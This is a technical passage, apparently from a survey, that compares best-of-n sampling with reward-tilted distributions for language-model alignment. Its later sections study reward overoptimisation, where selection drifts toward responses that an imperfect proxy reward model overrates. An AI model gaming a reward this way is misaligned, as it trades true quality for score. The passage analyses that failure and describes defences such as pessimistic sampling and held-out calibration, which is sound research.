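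Averaging over prompts hides the formula's error on individual prompts, because the formula assigns the same divergence to every prompt. If half the prompts call for long essays and the other half have two equally likely answers, the true average at n = 64 is about 1.9 nats, not the formula's 3.17, and neither half is close to that average.

To detect the error, a developer can save the full batch for each prompt and count the draws, k, that share the winning score. The formula is close to the true value if ties are rare, but the average of log(n/k) is the better figure if they are common. When the program breaks ties at random or by order of arrival, k should include different texts with equal scores. When it uses a fixed rule, such as preferring the shorter text, k should include only draws that remain tied under that rule, which are usually identical texts.

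Several batches per prompt are necessary because a rare better response can be absent from most batches, as in the five-response example. The batches must use the deployed sampling settings. A lower temperature or a top-k cutoff concentrates probability on fewer responses, so a prompt that produces no ties at temperature 1 may produce many in deployment. The divergence is then measured from the model with those settings, not from the original model.

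## Using best-of-n in place of exponential tilting

Exact sampling from a reward-tilted distribution takes C∞ draws on average, which can be billions or infinite. Best-of-n always stops after n draws, where n is about e times exp(KL). A developer might therefore run best-of-n and treat its output as a sample from the tilt with the same KL divergence from the base model. The two distributions are identical for some rewards, but for others best-of-n comes close to the tilt's average reward while producing a visibly different mix of responses.

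An identity from the first section measures the difference. The objective J(π) falls short of its maximum by β KL(π ‖ π*). Writing out J for both distributions and rearranging gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + (E_π*[r] − E_π[r])/β

If π and π* have the same KL divergence from the base model, the first two terms on the right cancel, and the divergence between π and π* equals the tilt's advantage in expected reward divided by β. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues use this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) to show that any method that nearly matches the tilt's reward at the same KL divergence must also produce nearly the same distribution. How near depends on β; at β = 0.1, even a reward shortfall of 0.05 corresponds to a divergence of half a nat.

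### When the two coincide

The density ratio of best-of-n is n u^(n−1), where u is the response's percentile. This equals n exp((n − 1) log u), the density ratio of a tilt with reward log u and β = 1/(n − 1). So with a continuous reward, best-of-n is an exact tilt that uses the log-percentile rather than the reward itself.

It is also a tilt of the reward r if log u is a linear function of r. Let F(r) be the share of base-model responses that score at most r, so that u = F(r). The condition is

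log F(r) = (r − b)/s for r ≤ b

where b is the highest possible reward and s > 0 sets the scale. The density ratio is then n exp((n − 1)(r − b)/s), so the matching tilt has

β = s/(n − 1)

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when no two responses tie, this is the only case in which the two distributions are equal.

Under this condition, a base-model response falls short of the maximum reward by an exponentially distributed amount with mean s. For the best of n responses, the shortfall is also exponential, with mean s/n. For example, if the average base-model response is 1 point below the maximum, best-of-16 is exactly the tilt with β = 1/15, and its average response is 1/16 of a point below. This equivalence holds for every n with the same reward, and only the matching β changes.

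Uniformly distributed rewards come close to the condition, because log u is almost linear near u = 1, where most selected responses fall. The KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilt with the same KL divergence from the base model is 0.02 nats at n = 4 and 0.00005 at n = 100. The uniform case matters because the win rate against a fresh base-model response is the expected percentile, and percentiles are uniform whatever the reward. Best-of-n is therefore a nearly optimal way to raise the win rate for a given KL divergence. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, credit Gui, Garbacea and Veitch with an earlier proof of this.

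A model with finitely many responses can't meet the condition exactly, but the error can be tiny. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the logarithm of their rank. For n ≥ 4, the divergence from best-of-n to the tilt is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With 100 responses and n = 10, this is 0.000016 nats.

### Normal rewards and the square-root ceiling

Suppose instead that the rewards are normal with standard deviation σ. The tilt raises the mean by σ²/β and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from the base model. Eliminating β gives

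gain in expected reward = σ √(2 KL)

The table compares best-of-n with the equally distant tilt for σ = 1.

| n | KL from base (nats) | Matching β | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, tilt | KL from best-of-n to tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.52 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.29 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.67 |
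| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.25 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 0.81 |

Best-of-n gets between 91% and 95% of the tilt's gain, and its share rises with n. However, the two reward distributions also become less alike as n rises. Under the tilt, rewards keep their standard deviation of 1, while the best of 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.43. The tilt returns a reward above 3.69 in 16% of cases and one below 1.69 in another 16%. Best-of-100 returns a reward in each of these ranges about 1% of the time.

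No other method can beat the tilt's gain at the same KL divergence. Mroueh shows that σ √(2 KL) is also a ceiling for many rewards that are not normal. The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which here follows from the fact that the divergence between π and any tilt is at least zero. Let μ be the base model's mean reward, G the gain of π over μ, and t any positive tilt strength, in the role of 1/β. Then

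KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ tG − log E_π_ref[exp(t(r − μ))]

The assumption is that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model, which means that the last term is at most t²σ²/2 for some σ. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Rearranging gives G ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice, t = √(2 KL)/σ, gives

G ≤ σ √(2 KL)

The bound holds for any method, including best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because the proof uses only the KL divergence of π. Mroueh suggests that the bound explains experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the reward model's score rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence under both methods.

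Best-of-n's KL divergence from the base model grows like log n, and its reward gain grows at most like the square root of that divergence. With normally distributed rewards, doubling the gain of best-of-100 takes about two million draws.

The upper bound on reward gain is higher if high rewards are more common than a normal distribution allows. For sub-gamma rewards, whose upper tail can decay as slowly as an exponential, Mroueh's bound is σ √(2 KL) + c KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls. Mroueh notes that no algorithm can exceed the square-root bound unless the base model has a heavier reward tail.

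Heavier tails also make best-of-n a worse substitute for the tilt. This comparison is for n = 100, with the tilt always at the same KL divergence from the base model:

| Rewards under the base model | Best-of-100's gain as a share of the tilt's | KL from best-of-100 to tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential shortfall below a maximum | 100% | 0 |
| Uniform | nearly 100% | 0.00005 |
| Normal | 93% | 0.49 |
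| Exponential upper tail | 76% | 1.10 |

In the last row, the tilt puts much of its probability on rare, very high rewards that 100 draws seldom include. Best-of-n is defined for any reward distribution, but with a tail like this one the tilt exists only if β is larger than the tail's scale, because otherwise Z is infinite.

### Equivalence for long sequences

Yang and colleagues study what happens as responses grow longer, under simplifying assumptions. The base model is memoryless, so it draws each of the m tokens independently from the same distribution p. The reward is the log-likelihood of the response under a second memoryless distribution q, so it is a sum of token scores. All token probabilities are bounded away from zero, and no two tokens have the same probability under either distribution.

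The KL budget is δ nats per token, or mδ in total for a response of m tokens, and n = exp(mδ). Under these assumptions, the probability and reward of a response depend only on its composition, the share of positions that each token occupies. A composition whose KL divergence from p is D nats has probability roughly exp(−mD), so n draws include nearly every composition within δ nats of p and almost none outside. Best-of-n picks the one with the highest reward, which is also the composition that the tilt with the same KL budget produces on average.

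The two methods therefore reach the same reward per token, and the identity at the start of the section turns this into a statement about distributions:

(1/m) KL(π_n ‖ π*) → 0 as m grows

The theorem covers only the divergence per token, which is the total divided by m. The total can grow, although the paper's introduction describes the divergence itself as vanishingly small. For normal rewards, the total grows like half the logarithm of the KL budget, as in the table above. At n = 10,000 it is 0.81 nats, which is only 0.0016 nats per token over 500 tokens, yet the two distributions of whole responses still differ noticeably.

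The division also hides a constant. With n = exp(KL budget), best-of-n's KL divergence from the base model is about one nat below the budget. Even for the reward with an exponential shortfall, best-of-n then diverges from the tilt that uses the whole budget by about e − 2 ≈ 0.72 nats. To match a given tilt, a developer needs n ≈ exp(KL + 1).

The theorem also requires n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response needs e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21. In practice, n stays fixed as responses get longer. A sum of many independent token scores then becomes approximately normal, so the divergence approaches the value in the table for normal rewards, which is 0.49 nats for n = 100, rather than zero.

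Selecting among whole responses also makes tokens dependent when the tilt leaves them independent. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token responses and two draws, in which the highest-scoring token has a base probability of 0.2. Best-of-2 puts this token in each position with probability 0.334. If the positions were independent, the token would fill both 11.2% of the time, but it actually does so 7.8% of the time.

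Their numerical checks found much closer agreement than the theorem guarantees. With three possible tokens, responses of length 10 and only three draws, best-of-n and the tilt produced responses with very similar average compositions. They also drew p and q at random and compared the two methods at equal KL budgets. With more than 1,000 symbols, the divergence between the methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 symbols, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

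The figure of 0.01 nats may depend heavily on how the random distributions were generated. A common method is to draw a uniform random number for each symbol and divide by the total. The logarithm of a uniform number falls below its maximum by an exponentially distributed amount, which is exactly the case where best-of-n and the tilt coincide, so close agreement is expected. Another method starts from exponential random numbers, which makes every distribution equally likely. For a large alphabet and n = 100, the divergence is then about 0.3 nats. The check is therefore weak evidence about reward models, because their scores may be distributed differently.

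Balasundaram and Rameshwar drop the assumption that tokens are independent and let each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones. The reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring windows. They also assume that the model can eventually get from any window to any other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. With n = exp(mδ), the divergence per token still goes to zero. The proof replaces the composition of a response with the frequencies of its transitions from one window to the next.

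This brings the theory closer to language models, which condition on earlier text, but the assumption that the reward is a sum of local terms is still restrictive. It can hold for a repetition penalty or a style score, but it usually fails for the correctness of a proof, because one wrong step can make the whole proof worthless.

### Aiming at the tilt with a finite batch

Soft best-of-n, which picks among n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), approaches the tilt for any fixed β as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining error by

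KL(π* ‖ π_soft) ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)/n)

where π_soft is the distribution of the returned response and C is the coverage coefficient of the tilt. The sampler returns y with probability π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times the average of one over the batch's mean weight, given that y is in the batch. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the target can exceed the sampler's probability by a factor of at most 1 + (w(y) − 1)/n. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the target gives the bound.

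For the coding example with a 1% success rate and 1/β = 5, C is about 36. The divergence is 0.13 nats with 64 draws (the bound is 0.44) and 0.009 nats with 256 draws (the bound is 0.13).

The error fell to about a fifteenth with four times as many draws, much faster than the 1/n in the bound. A simple case contradicts the paper's claim that the 1/n rate cannot be improved. With two equally likely responses, one with three times the weight of the other, the divergence is 0.035 nats at n = 2 and 0.0011 at n = 10, a 32-fold drop for five times the draws. For a fixed target and large n, an expansion in powers of 1/n gives a divergence of roughly V/(2n²), where V is the variance of w under the target. The upper bound is still valid and is useful when n is not yet large compared with C.

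If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the developer knows nothing else about them, the paper's bound guarantees an error of at most ε nats when β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4nε). With n = 100 draws and ε = 0.1, β must be at least 0.27. A smaller β, which means a stronger tilt, may also keep the error within 0.1 nats, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce in a study of reward hacking, has only one setting. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. The average number of draws is μ + 1. The highest of these percentiles is below u with probability u exp(−μ(1 − u)), and differentiating this gives the density ratio

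w = (μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1))

Apart from the slowly varying factor μu + 1, this is an exponential tilt of the percentile. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the exact tilt of a uniform reward with the same expected value. At μ = 5, their formula gives an excess of about 0.0005 nats, compared with 0.012 for ordinary best-of-6, which uses the same average number of draws.

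Because μ can take any positive value, the method can also reach KL divergences between those of best-of-2 and best-of-3, for example, which helps when a developer wants a small, precise departure from the base model. Its advantage in accuracy disappears at larger n because ordinary best-of-n is already almost exact for uniform rewards.

Khalaf and colleagues justify the assumption of uniform rewards by noting that a developer can replace each reward with its percentile. This doesn't change the output of best-of-n or best-of-Poisson, since both use only the order of the rewards, but it does change the tilt they approximate. With normal rewards, best-of-Poisson at μ = 99 and best-of-100 have nearly the same output, and both are about half a nat from the tilt of the original reward. Of these two methods and soft best-of-n, only soft best-of-n converges to the tilt of the original reward for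 any reward distribution.

### When the substitution fails

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so with few distinct responses it can have a much lower expected reward than the exponential tilt with the same KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses, whose base probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half the time and has an expected reward of 0.24. The tilt with the same KL divergence, 0.42 nats, returns the middle response only 19% of the time and the best one 34% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.32. Best-of-n would return each response with the same probability if the top reward were 0.17 instead of 0.82. In the paper's plot, best-of-n is close to the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL divergence only at around n = 50, when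 it nearly always returns the best response.

Tied rewards cause a different problem. If the reward is pass or fail and best-of-n breaks ties at random, best-of-n is exactly a tilt, because both methods change only the share of passing responses. But neither β = s/(n − 1) nor the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the right tilt. In the coding example, the formula gives 3.17 nats for best-of-64, and the tilt with that KL divergence returns a correct program 80% of the time. Best-of-64 succeeds only 47% of the time, which matches a tilt with β ≈ 0.22. With pass-or-fail rewards, a developer should choose β to match best-of-n's pass rate.

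The square-root relation also breaks down at large KL if the reward is bounded. The gain can't exceed the distance from the average reward to the maximum, so it levels off while σ √(2 KL) keeps rising. A bounded reward does not by itself make best-of-n a worse match for the tilt, as the uniform case shows.

Best-of-n with one n for all prompts also differs from the tilt in how it distributes KL divergence across prompts. Mroueh states the alignment problem with a limit on the average KL divergence over prompts, and the optimal solution is a tilt with the same β for all of them. This tilt moves further from the base model on prompts where rewards vary more, while best-of-n has nearly the same KL divergence on every prompt without tied rewards. Suppose rewards are normal, with σ = 0.5 on half the prompts and σ = 2 on the other half. At β = 0.5, the tilt has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats on the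 first half and 8 on the second, which averages 4.25 nats, and its average reward gain is also 4.25. With a KL divergence of 4.25 nats on every prompt, the average gain is at most 3.64.

Best-of-n fails most seriously when the application needs responses in the tilted distribution's proportions as well as a high reward. In the example from the section on approximate samples, with normal rewards, β = 0.25 and a KL divergence of 8 nats, best-of-n matches this divergence at n of about 8,100. Its mean reward is then 3.80, close to the tilt's 4.00, but its total-variation error is 0.54. Rejection sampling with a capped reward and the same average number of draws has a lower mean reward, 3.44, but an error of 0.31, the smallest possible. Best-of-n is therefore better for returning one good response. The capped sampler is better for estimating how often the tilted model would do something or for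 collecting a varied set of responses, though even its error may be too large for these uses.

A developer can check how closely best-of-n matches the tilt by drawing about 10n responses and plotting the logarithm of each response's percentile against its reward. Only the top 3/n of responses matter much, because 95% of winners come from that range. If the points there lie near a straight line with slope k, best-of-n is close to the tilt with β = 1/(k(n − 1)). If the curve flattens towards the top, as it does for normal rewards, the tilt gives more weight to the very highest rewards than best-of-n does.

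## Choosing n when the reward model is imperfect

The previous sections treated the reward as correct, so more draws never made the output worse. In practice, the reward usually comes from a model that estimates quality imperfectly. In a large batch, the response with the highest score may be a poor one that the reward model overrates. True quality can therefore rise with n and then fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, and it also occurs in reinforcement learning.

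### A floor that no budget removes

Huang and colleagues distinguish the true reward r*, which the sampler never sees, from the proxy reward r̂, which it uses to select. Both lie between 0 and R_max. The proxy's mean squared error on base-model samples is

ε² = E_π_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]

A sampler is measured by its regret, which is the average true reward of a comparator minus that of the sampler. The comparator can be any distribution worth matching, such as the base model conditioned on being correct, and it replaces the target π* in the definitions of C and C∞. The sampler doesn't need to know the comparator, and the guarantees hold for every comparator at once. A developer can therefore compare the output with an ambitious comparator with a large C or a modest one with a small C.

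A small ε says little about responses that the base model seldom writes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy can misjudge the average reward of a distribution π by at most

|E_π[r̂] − E_π[r*]| ≤ √(C_π ε²)

where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π. If C_π is 100, an error of 0.01 on base-model samples can grow to 0.1.

Sometimes no algorithm can avoid this loss. Suppose the base model's responses fall into C equally likely groups. The proxy reward is 0 for every response, while the true reward is √(Cε²) in one good group and 0 in the others, so the mean squared error is ε². A comparator that returns only responses from the good group has coverage coefficient C and reward √(Cε²). The sampler observes nothing that identifies the good group, so for at least one choice of that group, it returns a good response with probability at most 1/C. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, its regret for that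 choice is at least 0.099, however many responses it draws.

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of ¼√(Cε²) on worst-case regret for any base model and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows. For every algorithm, some pair of true reward and proxy produces at least this much regret, but a particular reward model may do much better. For a fixed C, halving the bound requires a reward model with a quarter of the mean squared error.

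### The best-of-n bound and its balancing point

For best-of-n, the main theorem bounds the regret, up to a constant factor, by

R_max C log(R_max/ε)/n + √(nε²)

The first term falls with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's. The second term rises because best-of-n moves further from the responses on which the proxy is accurate. Best-of-n has a coverage coefficient of about n/2, so by the inequality above, the proxy can overrate its output by about √(nε²/2).

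The two terms are equal at

n = (R_max C log(R_max/ε)/ε)^(2/3)

With C = 100, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, this is about 1,300 draws. Ignoring constants, each term is then about 0.36, compared with a floor of about 0.1.

The constants can be filled in from earlier results. The regret is the sum of three differences:

- the comparator's true reward minus its proxy reward, which is at most √(Cε²) = 0.1;
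- the comparator's proxy reward minus that of best-of-n;
- the proxy reward of best-of-n minus its true reward, which is at most about √(nε²/2).

For the middle difference, best-of-n gets at least as high a proxy reward from a batch as any other selection rule, including the capped rejection sampler from the section on approximate samples. If the sampler takes N draws on average, its error is at most C/(4N), and it accepts nothing in n draws with probability at most e^(−n/N). The last column of the table adds the three parts, using the best N for each n.

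| n | C log(1/ε)/n | √(nε²) | Bound with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 1,300 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The bound is nearly flat between 500 and 1,300 draws, so the balancing formula gives only the order of magnitude of n. The guarantee no longer holds when n is far above the formula's value.

Huang and colleagues also show that regret can be as large as the rising term. For any n, there is a problem with a small C on which best-of-n has regret of order √(nε²), up to logarithmic factors. For example, suppose half of the base model's responses are good and one in 1,300 is faulty. The proxy scores the faulty ones just above the good ones, although their true reward is 0.36 lower. The proxy's mean squared error is only 10⁻⁴, but best-of-1,300 returns a faulty response 63% of the time, for a regret of 0.23.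 Best-of-10 almost always returns a good response.

At its balancing point, best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3), whereas the floor is of order ε. Halving best-of-n's regret therefore requires an eightfold reduction in mean squared error, while halving the floor requires a fourfold reduction. A second lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible for best-of-n, because for every n, some problem with a bounded C has regret of order ε^(2/3), again up to logarithmic factors. As stated, the result gives a different hard problem for each n, rather than one problem on which every n fails, so data from the problem at hand may still help in choosing n.

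### When best-of-n is nearly optimal, and how many draws any method needs

The guarantee is much stronger if the comparator's maximum density ratio is small. For n ≥ C∞, the regret is at most of order

R_max exp(−n/C∞) + √(nε²)

The chance of missing what the comparator would return now falls exponentially with n, rather than as C/n, so an n of about C∞ log(R_max/ε) is enough. The regret is then within a factor of √log(R_max/ε) of √(C∞ε²).

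This applies to the coding example from earlier sections, where 1% of the base model's programs are correct. The comparator that returns only correct programs has C = C∞ = 100. With ε = 0.01, about 460 draws are enough, and the regret is about 0.22 instead of 0.36. For graded rewards, C∞ may be enormous even if C is modest, which would make the stronger guarantee useless.

A separate result shows that any algorithm using n draws, with n below about 1/ε, has a regret of order 1/n on some problem with a small C, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if the proxy is perfect. Suppose one excellent response has reward 1, all others have 0, and the base model writes the excellent one once in 10,000 draws. A comparator that returns it 2% of the time has a C of only about 5. Selecting among 50 draws makes no response more than 50 times as likely, so it returns the excellent one at most 0.5%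 of the time, and the regret is at least 0.015.

Reaching the floor in every case therefore takes at least on the order of 1/ε draws. But best-of-n has to stop at around ε^(−2/3) draws, because with more draws the proxy's errors influence the selection too much.

### Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

The alternative proposed by Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It aims at the distribution that maximises

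E_π[r̂] − β(C_π − 1)/2

The penalty is their chi-squared divergence, which is half the usual one. The solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) max{(r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0}

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, and responses that score below λ have probability zero. To sample from this distribution, the algorithm does the following:

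1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0} over the batch is 1. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Go through a new batch of n responses, accepting each with probability (r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ), or zero if the score is below λ. Return the first accepted response.
4. If the batch runs out, return one more base-model draw.

The method is called pessimistic because its penalty grows faster than the possible error in the proxy. For a policy that always returns one response with base probability p, the KL penalty is β log(1/p), while the chi-squared penalty is β(1/p − 1)/2. The proxy can overrate this response by as much as ε/√p. With ε = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁴, the error can be 1, the whole range of the reward. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty is 0.009 and the chi-squared penalty is 5.

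The same reasoning gives the regret. The distribution π has the highest penalised proxy reward, so its proxy reward falls short of the comparator's by at most β(C − C_π)/2. Adding the proxy's possible errors on the two distributions gives

regret ≤ √(Cε²) + β(C − C_π)/2 + √(C_π ε²)

The last term is at most βC_π/2 + ε²/(2β), whatever C_π is, and therefore

regret ≤ √(Cε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

Setting β = ε/√C makes the right-hand side 2√(Cε²), which matches the floor up to a constant. In the running example, β is 0.001 and the bound is 0.2, compared with 0.45 for best-of-n. This calculation assumes exact sampling from π, but Huang and colleagues prove the same rate for the algorithm with finite n.

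The density ratio is at most 1 + R_max/β, because λ is never below −β. In the example this bound is 1,001, so a 99% chance of acceptance takes up to about 4,600 draws, plus the batch used to estimate λ. For a KL-regularised target with the same β, the bound is exp(R_max/β), which is e^1000 in the example.

A fair comparison, though, sets β separately for each penalty. Suppose proxy rewards are normal, with a maximum five standard deviations above the mean, and each β is set so that the average score rises by two standard deviations. Exact sampling then takes about 3,000 draws for the KL target and 60 for the chi-squared target. Best-of-n reaches the same average score with fewer than 30, so the chi-squared penalty does not save draws over best-of-n. If the proxy gives only two scores, the two penalties lead to the same distribution once their pass rates match, and exact sampling takes the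 same number of draws for both.

The practical advantage is that for a fixed β, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large n. True reward may still decline somewhat as n grows if a smaller n did better than the bound. The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer seldom knows, so the developer has to tune β instead of n.

### Experiments on maths and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (school maths problems), the college maths and chemistry questions in MMLU, and 512 problems from MATH, a harder set. They used four reward models and several small base models, and drew about 20,000 responses per prompt at temperature 1. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

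The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model when n = 8,192 (2¹³). Standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 points for Mistral-7B.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
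| LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, and at n = 8,192 it was lower than that of a single draw from the base model. The pessimistic method kept improving as n grew. With the better reward models there was little decline to correct, and on Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM the pessimistic method was clearly worse than best-of-n.

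Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. On MMLU, with only about 200 questions, standard errors ranged from about 5 to 11 points and no difference was clear. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the tables use its best β but a fixed n for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well.

They suggest that the gap is small because the true reward is pass-or-fail. The ideal comparator returns only correct answers, so C = C∞, and best-of-n is nearly optimal at the right n. They expect a larger gap with finer measures, such as the correctness of every step in a proof. A small trial with graded comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 was too noisy to show whether the gap is larger.

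This explanation doesn't account for how well best-of-n did at 8,192 draws, where the theory allows a large loss. The result fits better with the paper's observation that, on one GSM8K prompt, ARMO-RM scored the best correct answers above every incorrect one, so a larger n could only help. Mean squared error does not indicate whether a reward model ranks answers this way.

### Measuring win rate instead of reward

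Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring regret in win rate against fresh base-model responses, judged by the true reward. (Block also co-authored the earlier paper.) They argue that developers often train and evaluate on pairwise preferences, so a numerical true reward may not exist.

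They also replace the mean squared error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the share of pairs of base-model responses that the proxy and the true reward order differently. A pair tied under only one of them counts as half a disagreement. The pairwise error depends only on the order of the proxy scores, like best-of-n and unlike the mean squared error.

Under these definitions, the regret of best-of-n is at most of order

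n ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E[(w − M)+], with M = n/log(1/ε_pw)

For any algorithm, some problem has regret of at least the order of the minimum over M of M ε_pw + E[(w − M)+], where the second term is the comparator's excess mass above a cap M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

The mean squared error alone cannot determine the right n, because it combines the size of faults with their frequency. A fault of size 0.1 in one response out of 100 and a fault of size 1 in one out of 10,000 both give a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, but best-of-n starts to return the first at n of about 100 and the second at about 10,000. The pairwise error depends on how often faults occur, which determines when best-of-n starts to return them.

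*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses another measure that separates the two cases, (1/t) log E_π_ref[exp(t(r* − r̂)²)]. It approaches the mean squared error as t goes to zero and the largest squared error as t grows. At t = 10, it is about 0.0001 for the common fault and 0.12 for the rare one.

Sriraman and Block acknowledge that the two papers are consistent, although they regard the earlier negative result as an artefact of its assumptions. With pass-or-fail rewards, win rate and expected reward are equivalent, and best-of-n is near-optimal in both papers' analyses. With graded rewards, a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the pairwise error can be close to zero while the regret in expected reward is arbitrarily large. They also give cases in which the chi-squared method is far from optimal in win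 rate.

A developer who only wants users to prefer a chat system's answers can rely on the win-rate result. The expected-reward result is more useful when a few very bad responses cause most of the harm, because a win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally.

The new guarantee also requires a very accurate proxy. Since the excess mass is at most C/(4M), the lowest regret bound is of order √(C ε_pw). A single draw from the base model has a win rate of 50%, so a bound of 0.5 or more is uninformative. Even for a modest comparator, the best tenth of the base model's responses (C = 10, win rate 95%), the bound is informative only if the proxy misorders fewer than about one pair in 40. If the win rate is measured against another model, the guarantee worsens by a factor of that model's maximum density ratio to the base model, which can be huge for long responses.

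Best-of-n can still overoptimise under this measure. Sriraman and Block avoid this by drawing n responses and returning one at random from the top n/M, rounded up. With M = 100 and n = 1,000, the program picks one of the ten highest-scoring responses. No response becomes more than M times as likely as under the base model, however large n is, and the regret is at most of order

E[(w − M)+] + M ε_pw + 1/n

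This is simpler than the chi-squared method because it has no λ to estimate and no acceptance test, but M still needs tuning. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when the developer doesn't need to increase n safely.

### Finding the turning point on held-out data

Each of these formulas requires ε, ε_pw or C to give a usable n, and the reward model at hand may be far from the worst case. A developer can instead measure true reward on held-out prompts, using scores from human judges, a test suite, or a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every draw.

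For each prompt, draw m responses, score them with the proxy, and rank them from lowest to highest. Treating each as having base probability 1/m, best-of-n returns the response at rank i with probability

(i/m)^n − ((i − 1)/m)^n

Averaging the true rewards with these weights estimates the true reward of best-of-n. One pool of responses therefore gives the whole curve, without a new batch for each n. The pool should be several times larger than the largest n, because otherwise the estimate depends on very few responses.

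Only the top-ranked responses need true scores. More than 99% of winners come from the top 5/n fraction of the ranking, so with m = 10,000 and n = 1,000, scoring the top 50 is enough. Scoring the top 500 is enough for every n from 100 upwards. However, the estimate for one prompt is only about as precise as an average of 2m/n independent scores, or 20 at n = 1,000, so the curve has to be averaged over many prompts.

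HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the turning point by solving an equation. Let g(u) be the average true reward of base-model responses at proxy percentile u. Differentiating the expected true reward of best-of-n with respect to n and setting the result to zero gives

∫ g(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The program estimates g from paired proxy and true scores, solves for n and rounds the result.

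The true reward can have more than one turning point in n, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one whenever it is bounded and non-negative. Suppose responses are good (true reward 1) between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the proxy and above the 99.95th, and bad (true reward 0) elsewhere. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is then 15% at n = 1, 50% at n = 10, 5% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 10,000. Their claim does hold if g itself changes direction at most once, as when quality rises with the score and then falls. Plotting the curve over the full range of feasible n is therefore safer than trusting the first solution of the equation.

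In their experiments, the n at which true reward peaked depended on the reward model. They trained small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, labelled by a larger reward model whose scores counted as the true reward. In some runs with 25% of the labels flipped, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered true reward from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which is the same as sampling from the base model.

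If n is already fixed, tuning how strongly soft best-of-n favours high scores is another way to limit optimisation against the reward model. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues used a proxy reward that was wrong only for the 5% of responses it scored highest. When n was about 50 or more, best-of-n picked from that 5% more than 90% of the time, and tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

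Picking the highest point of a noisy curve overstates the gain, so a second set of prompts should be used to confirm it. If several values of n do equally well within the error, the smallest needs the fewest samples and is least exposed to reward model faults too rare to appear in the held-out data. The curve does not justify choosing an n outside the measured range. The curve is also an average over prompts, so the n that is best on average may be too large for some of them. The calibration needs repeating after any change to the base model, the sampling settings or the reward model.

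We can use the same scores to choose M for the rule that picks at random from the top n/M responses. For each M, the average true reward of the top 1/M of held-out responses estimates the rule's expected true reward. Once M is fixed, increasing n only makes the cutoff more precise.

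## Guiding generation step by step with an accurate value function

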